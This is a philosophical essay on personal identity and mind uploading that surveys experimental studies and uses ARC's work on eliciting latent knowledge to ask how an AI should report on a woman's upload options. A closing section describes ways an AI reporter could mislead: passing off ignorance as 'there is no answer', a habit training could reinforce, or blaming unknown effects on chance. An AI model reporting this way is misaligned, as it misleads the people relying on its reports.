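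Any respondents who agreed with Parfit that the teletransporter question has no answer are probably among the 24.8% listed as "other" in the published totals. Disagreement among the remaining respondents is not evidence for his view. In the same survey, 66.9% of philosophers favoured atheism and 18.9% theism, and hardly anyone concludes that there is no fact about whether God exists. An AI also can't turn the 54.2% into a probability that Ada will die. Bourget and Chalmers don't treat their results as a guide to the truth, because it isn't clear that philosophers' views tend to converge on it.

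*What are memories made of?* (Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists that bears on whether a scan would capture what Ada remembers. About 70% agreed that the brain maintains long-term memories mainly through the pattern and strength of the connections between neurons. The median respondent gave a probability of about 40% that an emulation could in theory be made from the structure of a preserved brain, and expected the first human emulation around 2125, much later than the "next few decades" in the Asimov Press essay. These estimates don't bear on whether the emulation would be the person whose brain was emulated.

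Among the general public, approval of mind uploading is associated with traits that have little to do with theories of identity. In *What makes people approve or condemn mind upload technology?* (2018), Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found that people who knew a lot of science fiction approved of it more, while people who were easily disgusted by sexual matters condemned it more. These are correlations, and someone can approve of the technology without a view on who would wake up after using it.

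### How the telling changes the answer

Williams argued that framing changes how people judge the same case, and Nichols and Bruno tested this in *Intuitions about personal identity*. They found that framing does affect whether people think a person must keep his psychological characteristics to survive. When the question is open-ended and abstract, people tend to emphasize psychological characteristics. In one type of case, surgeons move Jim's brain into another body, and people tend to judge that the patient is still Jim if his memories survive but not if the surgeons erase them.

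The philosopher Theodore Sider has suggested that ordinary thought may contain two concepts of a persisting person, each responsible for one set of verdicts. If so, Ada's question is ambiguous, and we could ask her which concept she means. But a framing effect doesn't establish that there are two concepts, since wording also changes people's answers to probability problems that have only one correct solution.

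In *Folk concepts of person and identity*, a reply to Nichols and Bruno, Berniūnas and Dranseika dispute the conclusion that people ordinarily regard psychological continuity as necessary for personal identity. They argue that people can think an individual has survived while no longer counting it as a person. For example, someone might say that a patient in a permanent coma is still Jim but no longer a person. The paper also includes new evidence that people do not treat psychological continuity as necessary for either survival or personhood.

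In two later sets of experiments, the way the story was told may have had a large effect on people's answers. Weaver and Turri, in *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, gave online participants in the United States a story about Derek, who steps into a teletransporter at home. A figure steps out on Venus, and Derek's wife greets him happily. De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, asked people to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of them. In some versions, the scientists then killed "the original you" and the copy woke up. Some participants also read a description of what waking up as the copy was like.

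| Story | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Derek teletransports to Venus (Weaver and Turri) | The man on Venus is Derek | 86% |
| Scientists copy you and kill the original (De Freitas and Rips) | The copy is you, or both are | 24% |
| The same, with a description of waking up as the copy (De Freitas and Rips) | The copy is you, or both are | 61% |
| Scientists copy you and the original lives (De Freitas and Rips) | Both are you | 13% |

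In each of the first three stories, one exact copy is left and the original is gone. The stories differ in several ways, so the table doesn't isolate a cause. One is about Derek and the others are about the reader, and killing someone who is standing in the laboratory sounds worse than leaving an empty house behind. The second and third rows are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the added description. But that description isn't neutral. Participants are told that they "somehow switched bodies" and that they feel they are now in the copy's body, so the word "you" already refers to the copy when they are asked who "you" are.

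Williams thought that imagining such cases from the inside favours the continuing body, but here it favoured the copy. Participants seem to have followed whichever point of view the story gave them. An AI could describe procedure (b) to Ada accurately in either style, and her answer to her own question might depend on which one it chose.

### One person in two places

Weaver and Turri were mainly interested in division. Many philosophers assume that our concept of a person includes a rule that nobody can be in two places at once, and they tested whether ordinary judgements follow it. In their first experiment, 100 people read one of two stories. In the second, Derek wants to visit both his wife on Venus and his mother on Mars, and a figure steps out in each place. Asked what had happened, 70% said both that Derek hugged his wife and that Derek hugged his mother. Few chose the option that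 someone else hugged both women.

A second experiment, with 101 new participants, replaced the teletransporter with surgery. When doctors put each half of Derek's brain into a new body, 73% said that he hugged both women. So the result doesn't depend on people having learned from *Star Trek* to accept teletransportation. Answers did vary somewhat with the question, since only 56% in the first experiment placed Derek on both planets when asked to tick all the places where he was.

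These answers seem to support Parfit's doubt that our concept of a person contains a rule against branching. But the participants don't share his preference for saying that the patient is neither survivor. If ordinary usage decides what the word "person" allows, an AI that told Ada she would be neither emulation in (c) would be speaking differently from many people.

De Freitas and Rips doubt that the "both" answers show what people really believe. Identity is transitive, so if Derek is both the man on Venus and the man on Mars, those two must be one man. In their experiments, most people did not answer "both" when they had a reason to prefer one candidate. When the original was alive and participants read no description of life as the copy, 87% said that the original was them. In another experiment, 176 people read that the original had died, and then that scientists had revived it. Of those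 who had identified with the copy, 23% switched to the original, as if only one of the two could be them, but 41% switched to "both".

When the original disappears and two equal copies arrive, "both" becomes the most common answer in these experiments too. De Freitas and Rips gave a version of the Derek story to 269 people, and 62% of those asked who was Derek at the end said that both men were. The researchers asked the others which of the men could get into bed with Derek's wife, expecting a practical question to make people think harder, but 57% still said both. The difference was statistically significant but small. The list of answers did not include "neither", which is Parfit's preferred description, so anyone who wanted to give that answer would have had to choose "I am not sure".

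In the last experiment, 103 people imagined themselves arriving at two houses and then chose the picture that best matched what they had managed to imagine. Only 26% chose two consciousnesses seeing the world at the same time. The others chose a single consciousness that flipped between the houses, saw them on a split screen, or saw one scene laid over the other. Yet their average agreement that they would exist at both houses was 78 out of 100. De Freitas and Rips conclude that people can say they would be in both places but cannot represent themselves that way.

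This may ask too much of imagination. The student in Parfit's physics exam has two streams of consciousness, but neither includes awareness of the other, so he never experiences having two. Similarly, neither arrival would experience being in both houses at once, so a participant who could not picture that might still believe that both arrivals were him.

The logical objection also depends on the premise that the two arrivals are different people, since "both" conflicts with transitivity only if they are. Someone who thinks that Derek is now one person with two bodies, a description that Parfit considered in 1971, can answer "both" without contradiction. De Freitas and Rips did not ask participants whether the two arrivals were the same person, so their results can't distinguish people who reason badly about identity from people who have an unusual view of Derek.

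### Moral character and "the same person"

Most people seem to weigh memories, intentions and character traits differently, whereas Parfit counts them equally as psychological connections. Strohminger and Nichols (2014) asked people to imagine Jim, who receives a brain tissue transplant after a car accident. In one version he wakes up without his memories, and in another without a conscience, unable to tell right from wrong or to be moved by suffering. People were less willing to agree that the patient was "still Jim" when he had lost his conscience than when he had lost his memories.

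Strohminger and Nichols (2015) then studied people who had seen such changes happen. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, they recruited 248 relatives and friends of patients through online support groups. Of the patients, 114 had Alzheimer's disease and 76 had frontotemporal dementia, which often damages empathy and self-restraint. The other 58, included for comparison, had amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Three-quarters of the respondents described a spouse or partner.

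Respondents rated how far the patient was "still the same person underneath" on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.2 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much the illness interfered with daily life, so severity alone doesn't explain the pattern. Strohminger and Nichols then used a statistical model to estimate the contribution of each kind of change while controlling for the others. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change. The figure was 0.15 for difficulty with language and close to zero for memory loss.

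Memory may still make a difference. In a separate model of the Alzheimer's patients, the estimate for memory loss was 0.28. This was not statistically significant, but with only 114 patients the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The respondents had also chosen to join a support group and complete a long questionnaire. The same person rated the patient's morals, the patient's identity and the state of their relationship, so a wife who is grieving or angry might mark her husband down on all three. Strohminger and Nichols found that a model in which perceived identity change damages the relationship fitted the data better than the reverse, but a survey taken at one time can't establish which came first.

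If Ada's sister judged the emulation in (b) as these relatives judged the patients, she would mind the missing 5% far more if it included Ada's kindness than if it included memories of a few holidays. But the relatives were judging someone else's identity. Strohminger and Nichols leave open whether people give moral traits the same weight when judging their own, and cite some evidence that they give them less.

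Researchers also disagree about whether any of these studies measures numerical identity, or only how much someone has changed. Berniūnas and Dranseika raised this doubt about the earlier experiments, and Schwenkler, Byrd and colleagues tested it in *One—But Not the Same*. They built on an experiment by Kevin Tobia (2015) about Phineas, a railway worker whose character changes after an iron spike passes through his head. Tobia found that people were more inclined to call Phineas a different person after the accident if he had changed from kind to cruel than from cruel to kind.

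Tobia had tried to make the question about numerical identity. His participants read about two men, Art and Bart, who disagree about the case. Art thinks that one person has changed, while Bart thinks that Phineas no longer exists and a different person has replaced him. Schwenkler and colleagues gave nearly the same story and the same disagreement to 301 people, and kept 268 for the main analysis. They also asked how many people the story described, not counting Art, Bart or the doctors.

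On a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Art) to 7 (strong agreement with Bart), the average was 3.32 when Phineas became cruel and 2.65 when he became kind. The direction of the change mattered, as Tobia had found, though both averages are on Art's side of the midpoint. But it made almost no difference when participants counted how many people there were. Of those who read that he became cruel, 92% said there was one person, as did 93% of those who read that he became kind. Participants also tended to agree that the man after the accident had been born in Brooklyn, where Phineas grew up.

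Schwenkler and colleagues then applied the method to Jim's transplant. They also removed a clue from the story. In the original, the patient "has lost his memories", which implies that he existed before the operation and had memories then. In the new version, he just has no memories. They report that the two experiments together support the criticism.

The counting question is a better test of numerical identity than "same person", because people rarely exaggerate when they count. The relatives' answers still have value, since they may have been reporting the loss of what they loved in the patient, which can matter a great deal whether or not the patient is numerically the same. But an AI would be misreading these studies if it cited them to tell Ada that she would *die* by losing her conscience.

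Counting isn't a complete solution for uploads either. Phineas has one body throughout, and his story has no second candidate for being him. Weaver and Turri's stories have two bodies, and most people apparently still thought both belonged to Derek. Someone who answered "one person" in (c) might mean that Ada was in two computers, or might be counting the emulations as copies of a single character.

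### Caring about the person who results

Some studies come closer to measuring concern. In one, described by De Freitas and Rips, Jan Woike and colleagues (2020) asked people to imagine splitting into two and to divide $100,000 between the copies. Most gave each copy half. This need not reflect any belief about identity. A mother can divide her estate equally between two daughters because she cares about both, and we would expect people who cared about both copies to split the money evenly whether they thought they would be both, one or neither. De Freitas and Rips, however, treat the even split as an apparent violation of transitivity.

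In one experiment from *On Intertemporal Selfishness* (Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky, 2011), graduating students read either that a person's identity changes a great deal at that age or that its core stays the same. Those who read about change were less willing to wait for a more valuable reward. People seem to care less about their future selves, at least where money is involved, when they expect to be less psychologically connected to them.

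This doesn't refute Steuwer, who denies that concern *should* follow connectedness. He could say the students were making a mistake, like people who spend their pensions early. Choices about rewards are also very different from the fear of torture that his examples rely on. A student might happily let her future self go without a gift voucher and still be terrified to hear that someone would hurt her in ten years.

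Shaun Nichols, Nina Strohminger and two colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, found that Tibetan Buddhist monastics feared death more than Hindus, Westerners, or lay Buddhists in Tibetan and Bhutanese communities did, even though the monastics denied the continuity of the self especially strongly. The monastics were also the least willing to give up a slightly longer life so that someone else could live longer. The researchers had expected them to be more generous and less afraid of death. If fear of death depends on belief in a continuing self, people who reject that belief should fear death less.

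The groups differ in many ways besides their view of the self, so the comparison can't show that the doctrine causes the fear. Monastic training may involve much thinking about death, or frightened people may be more likely to enter a monastery. People can also sincerely accept a doctrine without it changing how they feel, and Parfit admitted that his own view was hard to believe at an intuitive level. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that Ada would stop worrying about the scan if she became convinced that identity was not a deep fact.

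The data don't settle whether the monastics *ought* to be afraid. Parfit could call their fear a habit left over from a false belief, and Butler could say that it shows what everyone knows about the self in spite of doctrine. Both readings fit the data. In *Philosophy (Psychology): Personal Identity*, a video about their research, Strohminger and Nichols similarly say that data can't settle what identity ought to be but can show how people think about it in everyday life.

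If Ada's reasons depend on what she herself values, the studies can't establish what those reasons are, because they report averages over other people. Seventy per cent of a sample may say that Derek hugged both his wife and his mother, and most people who imagine dividing may share their money equally, but Ada may still want only one successor and care more about her memories than her manners. To find out what she values, somebody would have to describe the procedures to her, preferably in more than one way, and ask.

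## Choosing what the AI should report

Once an AI has described the procedures and Ada has said what she values, an identity verdict (a yes or no to "will that be me?") may not add anything. Parfit's two claims suggest an argument for leaving it out.

1. When Ada knows all the continuities, her question is empty. So the AI has no hidden answer to it that anyone could elicit.
2. Identity is not what matters in survival. So Ada loses nothing of value if the AI gives her no verdict.
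3. The AI should therefore report the relations that do matter.

### Whether the AI has a hidden answer

Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a model knows, but they list signs that together strongly suggest it knew a better answer than the one it gave. In such cases, the question is about something definite in the world, with observable effects that people roughly understand. That thing also makes a difference to the model's predictions, and some feature of the model's computation tracks it and improves those predictions. The missing diamond case shows all these signs.

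Ada's question about (b) is different. The emulation will use the same words, and a camera will record the same footage, whether or not it is correct to call the emulation Ada, so training does not push the predictor to track the answer. This holds even if reductionism is false. If Ada were a soul, and souls had no effect on memory or behaviour, there would be a true answer about where her soul went, but the predictor would have had no way to learn it.

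Animalists have a better objection to step 1. They think Ada is asking whether a certain living animal will still exist, and a good predictor does track that. A direct translator could work out that the answer is no, much as it works out where the diamond is. When ARC announced its work on the problem, it called learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty. Here much of that difficulty is in working out what Ada means by "me". If she uses it for a living body, the truthful translation is "no", and if she uses it for whoever has her memories and plans, it is "yes". The translator lacks an answer only if her concept has no rule for a case like (b), as Parfit believes. An empty question can still have an answer, so step 1 also needs the premise that her concept leaves the case open.

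Someone who has replaced some components of his audio system might ask whether he still has the same system. Parfit thinks it would be clearer to ask whether, given that he has replaced those components, it would be correct to *call* it the same system. An AI could divide Ada's question in the same way, first telling her what will happen and then discussing what to call the result. If it told her only that the question was about what to call the result, she might enter the scanner without knowing that it would destroy her brain.

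### What Ada could lose without a verdict

Step 2 is too quick to conclude from the unimportance of identity that an answer would be useless. Ada may want an answer for reasons unrelated to concern for her own future, such as finding out who will own her flat.

If Parfit is wrong, saying nothing about identity could also leave out something she needs to know. On Mark Johnston's view, only a determinate "no" removes what matters, so for anyone who accepts it, "there is no answer" is good news about (b) and "no" is terrible news. If an AI listed the continuities without mentioning identity, such a person couldn't tell which of the two applied unless they already knew what their concept of a person implied about emulations. An AI that gives no verdict should at least explain why.

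Even if both steps were secure, they would not establish which relations the AI should report. Parfit writes that the question of what does matter has several possible answers. In the same essay, he says that what matters is that at least one living person will be psychologically continuous with him "and/or" have enough of his brain. He can leave that choice open because he is discussing division, in which each survivor has half of his brain as well as his psychology. The choice matters in (b), because the emulation gives Ada nothing that matters if she needs both, but nearly all of it if psychological continuity is enough. So the argument supports having the AI report the relations, but not having it decide which of them matter.

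### Four answers about procedure (b)

An AI that knows everything in the description of (b), but not whether the emulation will be conscious, could answer Ada in four ways.

- It could give an identity verdict: "No, the emulation will not be you." An AI with a psychological view of identity would say: "Yes, as long as the emulation is conscious, it will be you."
- It could deny that there is an answer: "Nothing settles whether the emulation will be you."
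- It could give a full relation report: "The scanner will destroy your brain, and no part of it will go on working. One computer will then run one emulation. The emulation will keep about 95% of the psychological connections that you would normally keep from one day to the next, and it will have them because the scanner copied them. I can list the ones it will lose. I do not know whether it will be conscious."
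- It could report only the relations that carry value: "The emulation will keep 95% of what matters in your survival."

Of these, only the verdict answers the question as Ada asked it. But two AIs with exactly the same knowledge of the scan could give her opposite verdicts, and she could not tell from either verdict that they disagreed about a criterion rather than about the scanner. Parfit refuses to call the Replica on Mars the traveller partly because nothing is gained by a claim that is untrue or, at best, very controversial. The same could be said of a bare "yes" or "no" about (b).

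Denying that there is an answer is no more neutral. It contradicts the animalist, who thinks the answer is no, and Swinburne, who thinks there is an answer nobody can find. It also tells Ada very little, because an AI that shared Parfit's view could say the same about (b), about the two emulations in (c), and about an operation that would leave someone halfway between Ada and Greta Garbo. Ada would want to know which of these she was about to undergo.

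People who disagree about identity can all use the relation report without accepting each other's theories or the AI's. An animalist will read that the brain is gone and conclude that Ada dies. Someone who thinks any reliable cause of psychological continuity is enough for survival can read the same sentences and conclude that she survives, provided the emulation is conscious.

A relation report has to be selective, because readers don't want details about every synapse. One reasonable rule is to include any relation that a serious account of identity, or of what matters, relies on. For (b), that covers the brain, the psychological connections and their cause, the number of successors, and whether there will be any consciousness. Someone must judge which accounts are serious, but mistakes will usually mean including a fact that Ada doesn't need, which does less harm than leaving out one that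 she does.

The 95% is a summary too, because it counts every connection equally. The AI can reduce this problem by giving separate figures for memories, intentions and traits, and naming the losses Ada would probably ask about. It cannot remove the problem, because someone still has to decide what counts as one memory.

The report of what matters is shorter and probably more comforting. It sounds as factual as the relation report and contains the same number, but to produce it the AI must first decide how much each relation matters.

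### The weights inside a single score

Suppose that an AI scores a procedure by combining the share of Ada's psychological connections that continue, P, with the share of her brain that continues, B. It gives psychology a weight w between 0 and 1, and gives the brain the rest:

score = (w × P) + ((1 − w) × B)

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure either share this way. In (b), P is 0.95 and B is 0. The score is 0.95 if only psychology counts, 0 if only the brain counts, and 0.475 if each counts for half. The scanner, the computer and the emulation are the same in all three cases. An AI that told Ada she would keep "95% of what matters" would have set w to 1 without saying so.

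The choice of weights can also change which procedure looks best. Imagine that Ada has a fatal brain disease and her only alternative to (b) is a drug that would save her whole brain but erase 60% of her connections. For the drug, P is 0.4 and B is 1.

| Weight on psychology | Weight on the brain | Score for (b) | Score for the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.70 |
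| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two scores are equal when 0.95w = 0.4w + (1 − w), so w is about 0.65. An AI that gave psychology a weight of 0.7 would favour the scan, and one that gave it a weight of 0.6 would favour the drug. Ada could therefore get opposite advice from two AIs that agreed about every physical and psychological fact.

Adding the two shares is a choice. Peter Unger requires enough of the brain to continue, so for him no amount of memory could make up for losing the brain. Someone who thinks that psychological continuity counts only when the brain carries it might multiply the shares, which gives 0.95 × 0 = 0. In procedure (c), adding the two emulations' scores would give 1.9 on the psychological view, nearly twice the score of an ordinary night's sleep. Hardly anyone thinks that division is twice as good as survival, but no fact about the emulations rules out scoring it that way.

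A single score also mixes different reasons for wanting to survive. Parfit points out that people want to survive partly so that their hopes and ambitions will be fulfilled, and that they may also care about their future selves much as they care about relatives and friends. A third concern, which most people have, is looking forward to their own future experiences or dreading them. If Ada mainly wants someone to finish her book, the emulation might do that even if it isn't conscious, but whether it is conscious matters a great deal if she wants to look forward to next summer. Parfit says he would not look forward to the life his Replica took up where he left off, although he thinks this kind of concern may have no good basis.

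An AI can make the same kind of value judgement without using numbers, by choosing what to mention. If it tells Ada only that the emulation will remember her childhood and will want to finish her book, it has given the destruction of her brain no weight. So a report that includes only the relations that carry value is never purely factual, even when every sentence in it is true.

Even if there are facts about what matters, the difficulty with step 1 also applies to the idea that a well-informed AI could simply report them. A predictor can forecast the footage equally well whatever those facts are, so training it to predict doesn't reward it for representing them. It may learn what most people *believe* matters, because those beliefs affect what people say and do, but that is different from knowing what does matter.

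Christiano and colleagues similarly limit narrow elicitation to unambiguous questions, and they put the question of how good an action's consequences would be well outside it. According to *How is ARC planning to use ELK?*, ARC hopes to elicit key facts that people don't have about the consequences of an AI's proposed action, so that people can decide whether they like the proposal.

### Weights that Ada supplies

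Ada could decide in advance how much each thing matters and give the AI those weights. If she gives her psychology 80% of the weight and her brain 20%, the AI can tell her that (b) scores 0.76 on those weights and the drug scores 0.52. Both figures are correct whatever really matters in survival, because the AI is only applying weights that Ada chose and that it can repeat back to her.

But few people have such weights ready. In the experiments by De Freitas and Rips, a description of waking up as the copy made participants far more likely to identify with it. If Ada's weights are that unstable, the ones she gives an AI may reflect how it described the scan to her. And if there are truths about what people have reason to care about, whatever they value, her weights could also be mistaken, and calculating carefully with them would not correct the mistake.

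Often the AI would do better to tell Ada where the answer changes. In this example, it could say that the scan comes out ahead if her psychology gets more than about 65% of the weight, and the drug does if it gets less. Ada may find it easier to decide whether the weight should be above or below 65% than to choose an exact figure. The AI should also give her the relation report, in case she decides that adding the two shares together was the wrong approach.

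### Asking why something looks the same

Christiano and colleagues avoid most questions about identity by keeping to narrow elicitation. They think answers to unambiguous questions may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them time to grow wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. They argue that in a world that is going well, nobody should need an AI to rule on whether a doubtful case counts as being alive or healthy, because something has already gone wrong by the time that is unclear.

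Voluntary uploading doesn't fit this argument well, because surgeons and engineers could make it unclear whether Ada was alive by doing exactly what she asked. But Christiano and colleagues also discuss some borderline cases, and their approach to those is useful for hers.

In one example, an AI represents the world as constantly changing fundamental fields, and a person asks it whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. The AI should say yes, even if its model contains no lasting chair. The person thinks of the chair as a single lasting object, and that is how she explains why it looks practically identical at 7:05 and 7:06. If somebody had secretly replaced the chair with a matching one at 7:05, that explanation would be plainly wrong. The chair would look the same because somebody had chosen a good match, not because it had stood there undisturbed.

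If somebody replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, it would be harder to say whether it is the same chair, but it would be plainly wrong to say that nothing had happened to it. Christiano and colleagues conclude that it doesn't much matter whether such an object is the same, as long as the AI can distinguish between the explanations of why it looks the same.

They treat the case of people similarly. Suppose the woman on camera today looks just like the woman on camera yesterday. The normal explanation is that people don't change much in a day. The alternative is that someone kidnapped her and deliberately put a doppelganger in her place. The AI doesn't have to describe the kidnapping, which might involve technology that nobody watching could understand. Christiano and colleagues would even accept the answer that the resemblance came about by chance, because people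 would at least learn from it that the normal explanation is false.

Their last example of this kind is an AI that has to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. They don't expect the AI to say correctly whether the result is a strawberry, since it is unclear which arrangements of atoms count as one. But people can ask where the object came from. If it came from a strawberry plant, they can ask where that plant came from, and so on back to a plant that was alive before the AI did anything unusual. Nobody doubts that this earlier plant was a strawberry plant. If the AI assembled the object out of atoms, the same questions lead back to that assembly instead of to such a plant.

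Ada can ask the same kind of question about (b). The emulation talks like her because a computer is running a program that engineers made from a scan of her brain. The causes lead back to the woman who walked into the clinic that morning, who was certainly Ada. An AI can tell her all this without a theory of identity. It could also distinguish the emulation from a language model trained on her diary. The causes of what that model says lead back to Ada too, but through what she wrote rather than the structure of her brain.

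This kind of answer can also show what is unusual about (a). Christiano and colleagues imagine that Bob is asked for the capital of France and says "Paris". Normally he says it because he learned it in school. But if part of his brain were hollow, and a tiny machine inside worked out the answer and made his neurons produce the word, that explanation would be wrong. Ada's devices are different because they take over the work of the neurons that stored what she learned. To avoid misleading her, an explanation of why she says "Paris" after a year of surgery must include both that she learned it in school and that electronic devices now hold what her neurons used to hold.

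The method has limits when someone has chosen the unusual event. Christiano and colleagues mainly want people to find out when the normal explanation is false, so "it happened by chance" can be good enough. Ada already knows that the normal explanation will be false and needs to tell a faithful scan from a poor one, so she needs much more detail than their minimum. She also can't learn from the emulation's history whether a scanner is a good enough link between her and it. The emulation can be traced back to an undisputed Ada, just as the strawberry can be traced back to an undisputed plant, but philosophers disagree about what happens to her after that point.

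### Choosing someone to trust

If people can't ask an AI how good a distant future would be, they need another way to guide the AI. Christiano and colleagues sketch a delegation scheme as a rough illustration of why narrow elicitation might be enough.

A person starts by considering possible delegates, who could make decisions on her behalf. One might be herself tomorrow if the AI locks the door tonight, and another might be herself tomorrow if it doesn't. She asks the AI plain questions about what happens to each delegate, such as whether they get enough to eat, and picks the one whose decisions she would most trust, called H1. The AI then predicts which delegate H1 would pick (H2), which one H2 would pick, and so on for many steps. It chooses an action by predicting how much the last delegate would like each option. She only has to judge what happens over the next day or so, because later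 delegates, who should have learned more, judge the distant future.

The scheme doesn't require H1 to be the same person as whoever picks her. Christiano and colleagues expect people to choose their own near-future selves by default because people trust similar versions of themselves. Someone who was about to die, or who thought a friend would decide more wisely, could choose another person or even a machine. The scheme also allows a probability distribution over several delegates, so Ada could choose the two emulations in (c) with equal probability without asking whether she was either of them.

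To decide whether to trust the emulation in (b), she would want to know whether it still cared about what she cares about, whether it reasoned as well as she does, and whether anyone had tampered with it. A relation report could answer much of this. She would not need an identity verdict, because learning that the emulation was her would give her no reason to trust it if the scanner had damaged its judgement.

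However, Ada can trust a delegate's decisions without expecting to have the delegate's experiences. She might name her sister, for example, because she thinks her sister makes better decisions than any emulation would. An unconscious system with excellent judgement could also be a good delegate, but it wouldn't comfort someone who wanted to wake up. The scheme shows that one important decision need not depend on identity, but it doesn't resolve Ada's concern about her own future.

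A long series of delegates can also end with someone very unlike the person who started it. Fourteen successive copies would leave only about half of Ada's connections. Christiano and colleagues admit that small errors at each step could send the process off course, but they think ordinary life carries the same risk, because people's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. The scheme is also partly meant to produce change, since a delegate who never came to disagree with Ada about anything would not have grown wiser.

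### When a verdict is the right answer

Most questions about identity don't involve scanners. A patient about to have her appendix out may ask whether she will be the one who wakes up, and an AI should tell her that she will, assuming the operation goes well. Parfit would agree, because he thinks that questions about identity have answers in nearly all actual cases, and that someone who doesn't know one of these answers is missing information. If the AI explained the continuities instead, it would mislead her, because she would reasonably take the explanation to mean that her operation was unusual.

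The answer should be yes even if the patient has a mistaken theory of what she is. Christiano and colleagues discuss people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes the flu, while their AI knows that viruses do. Suppose ten people fall ill with the flu after a party, and the people asking can explain this only by miasma. Christiano and colleagues think the AI should answer that miasma was present, because the word refers to something real even though the theory behind it is wrong. If someone had poisoned the guests instead, the AI should answer that there was no miasma, because the pattern of illness would be the same only by coincidence. Christiano and colleagues add that the boundaries are fuzzy in such cases, and that deciding exactly what the AI should say is a job for philosophy.

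Suppose the appendix patient believes she is a soul. Even if there are no souls, her word "me" still tracks a brain and a mind that normally continue together. Both will still be there after the operation, so the AI can say yes. In (b), the mind may continue but the brain doesn't, so it is no longer clear what her word was tracking.

This suggests that the AI should answer yes or no when all the main accounts of what the person could mean by "me" lead to the same answer, and give a relation report when they don't. Animalists and psychological theorists both expect the patient to survive having her appendix out. They would also agree that an emulation made from a scan of Ada's sister would not be Ada. Swinburne thinks we can't be certain where a soul goes, but he treats continuity of brain and memory as good evidence. The AI can therefore answer with the ordinary confidence that such evidence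 allows.

Some people need a verdict even when those accounts disagree. If Ada leaves her flat to her sister "on my death", the executor has to decide whether to transfer it, and he can't settle that from a list of continuities. Parfit accepts that we may have to settle such questions for legal purposes. We might decide to call an audio system the same if the new components cost less than half its original price, or to say that a person continues to exist as long as surgeons replace less than half of her body. He regards these as decisions, not discoveries about what the words already meant.

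Once someone with the authority to decide when a person counts as alive has done so, an AI can apply that decision and get a true answer. Suppose the will says that Ada counts as alive while exactly one emulation with at least 90% of her connections is running. The AI can then say, "Under clause 4 of the will, Ada is alive, so her sister does not yet inherit." It must cite the clause, because otherwise the sister might think it had discovered that Ada survived the scan, when it has only compared the emulation's 95% with the will's 90% threshold.

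Different conventions can lead to different verdicts about the same emulation. An insurer's contract might define death as the permanent loss of all brain function, so the company would owe a payment on the day of the scan, even though Ada still counted as alive under the will. The AI could report both verdicts without contradicting itself, as long as it named the document each time. Whoever drafts the next version of the rules would have to decide whether anyone should be able to both collect life insurance and keep the flat.

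A convention can also fail to cover a case. If the clause had read only "while an emulation with at least 90% of her connections is running", it would not settle which of the two emulations in (c) should control the flat. The AI should report the gap and leave a court to fill it. Parfit thinks we shouldn't try to answer most problem cases, because answers may make us forget that the questions are empty. But he allows that adopting one description is sometimes convenient, if we take care that it doesn't mislead us. He finds it more convenient to describe a division as involving three different people. A court that adopted that description could treat the emulations as two claimants to a third person's estate, and divide the flat between them without ruling that either was Ada.

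## How a report can go wrong

An AI designed to give relation reports can still mislead Ada. Some mistakes come from how developers train it. Others appear only when Ada hears the report or a planning system acts on it.

### An unknown fact that passes for an empty question

Suppose Ada asks whether she will wake up after procedure (b), and the AI answers, "There is no fact of the matter about whether the emulation will be you." If Parfit is right, that may be true. But the AI also doesn't know whether the emulation will be conscious, and Ada may take its answer to cover that question too. She would then conclude that the possible outcomes differ only in what we call them, even though in one of them nobody wakes up.

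The mistake is easy to make because an AI can have several reasons for withholding a yes or a no, and they sound alike in conversation. "There is no answer" also sounds more expert than "I don't know". Training could make the mistake more likely. Nobody can check whether an emulation feels anything, so raters may never have grounds to mark "there is no answer" as wrong, and the AI could learn to give that answer to any hard question about uploads.

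Ada could expose this problem by asking the AI to suppose first that the emulation is conscious, and then that it isn't. If it is conscious, the AI can say that the remaining question may be about how to describe the result. If it isn't, the AI should say that nobody will wake up. If the AI answers "there is no answer" both times, it has failed to separate whether the emulation is conscious from how to describe the result.

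To correct this, the AI should first report what it doesn't know, along with any estimate it has and the grounds for it. Only after that should it raise the possibility that, if the emulation is conscious, the question is empty. It should also say which discoveries would change its answer, because Ada might sensibly wait ten years for better evidence about consciousness in computers. An AI would make the opposite mistake if it told her that science hadn't yet found out whether uploads survive. If Parfit is right, no experiment will settle that, and she would waste her time waiting for one.

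A reporter can also hide an unknown fact by attributing it to chance. Christiano and colleagues would sometimes allow this. In one of their examples, Alice asks Bob to pick a number between one and ten, and he says seven because tiny machines in his brain have influenced his neurons. They would accept "randomness" as the explanation, since people have no better one for an ordinary pick. By that standard, a reporter could also blame chance if a scanning fault made the emulation's small choices slightly different from Ada's. But Ada is paying for an accurate scan, so she needs to hear that something in the procedure is affecting those choices, even if the AI can't explain what it is.

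### A listener who hears a danger

Parfit worried that people who half believe in a further fact would misread "you will be neither", and "there is no answer" could be misread too. A woman who believes she is a soul is sure that there is an answer, so she takes the AI to mean that it doesn't know whether she will live, and she may start estimating her chances.

Suppose Ada has a fatal brain disease and must choose between a destructive brain scan, followed by an emulation that everyone agrees is conscious, and an operation that cures 70% of patients and kills the rest. The AI tells her that there is no answer to whether the emulation would be her. If she takes this to mean an even chance of dying, she will choose the operation. But none of the main theories gives her a 50% chance. An animalist thinks the scan is certain to kill her, and someone who accepts psychological continuity from any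 reliable cause thinks she is certain to survive. On Parfit's view, there is no unknown fact to which she could assign a probability of 50%. Ada could still arrive at that figure by being undecided between the first two theories, but she should know that it is her own estimate and reflects uncertainty about which theory is right.

Her next question will often show how she has understood the answer. If she asks what her chances are, or whether the clinic could run another test, she probably thinks the AI is missing a fact. The AI could also ask her what she thinks would be different if the answer were yes. If she says she would see the room afterwards instead of only darkness, she may be asking whether the emulation will be conscious, or she may believe in a further fact, and the AI can ask which.

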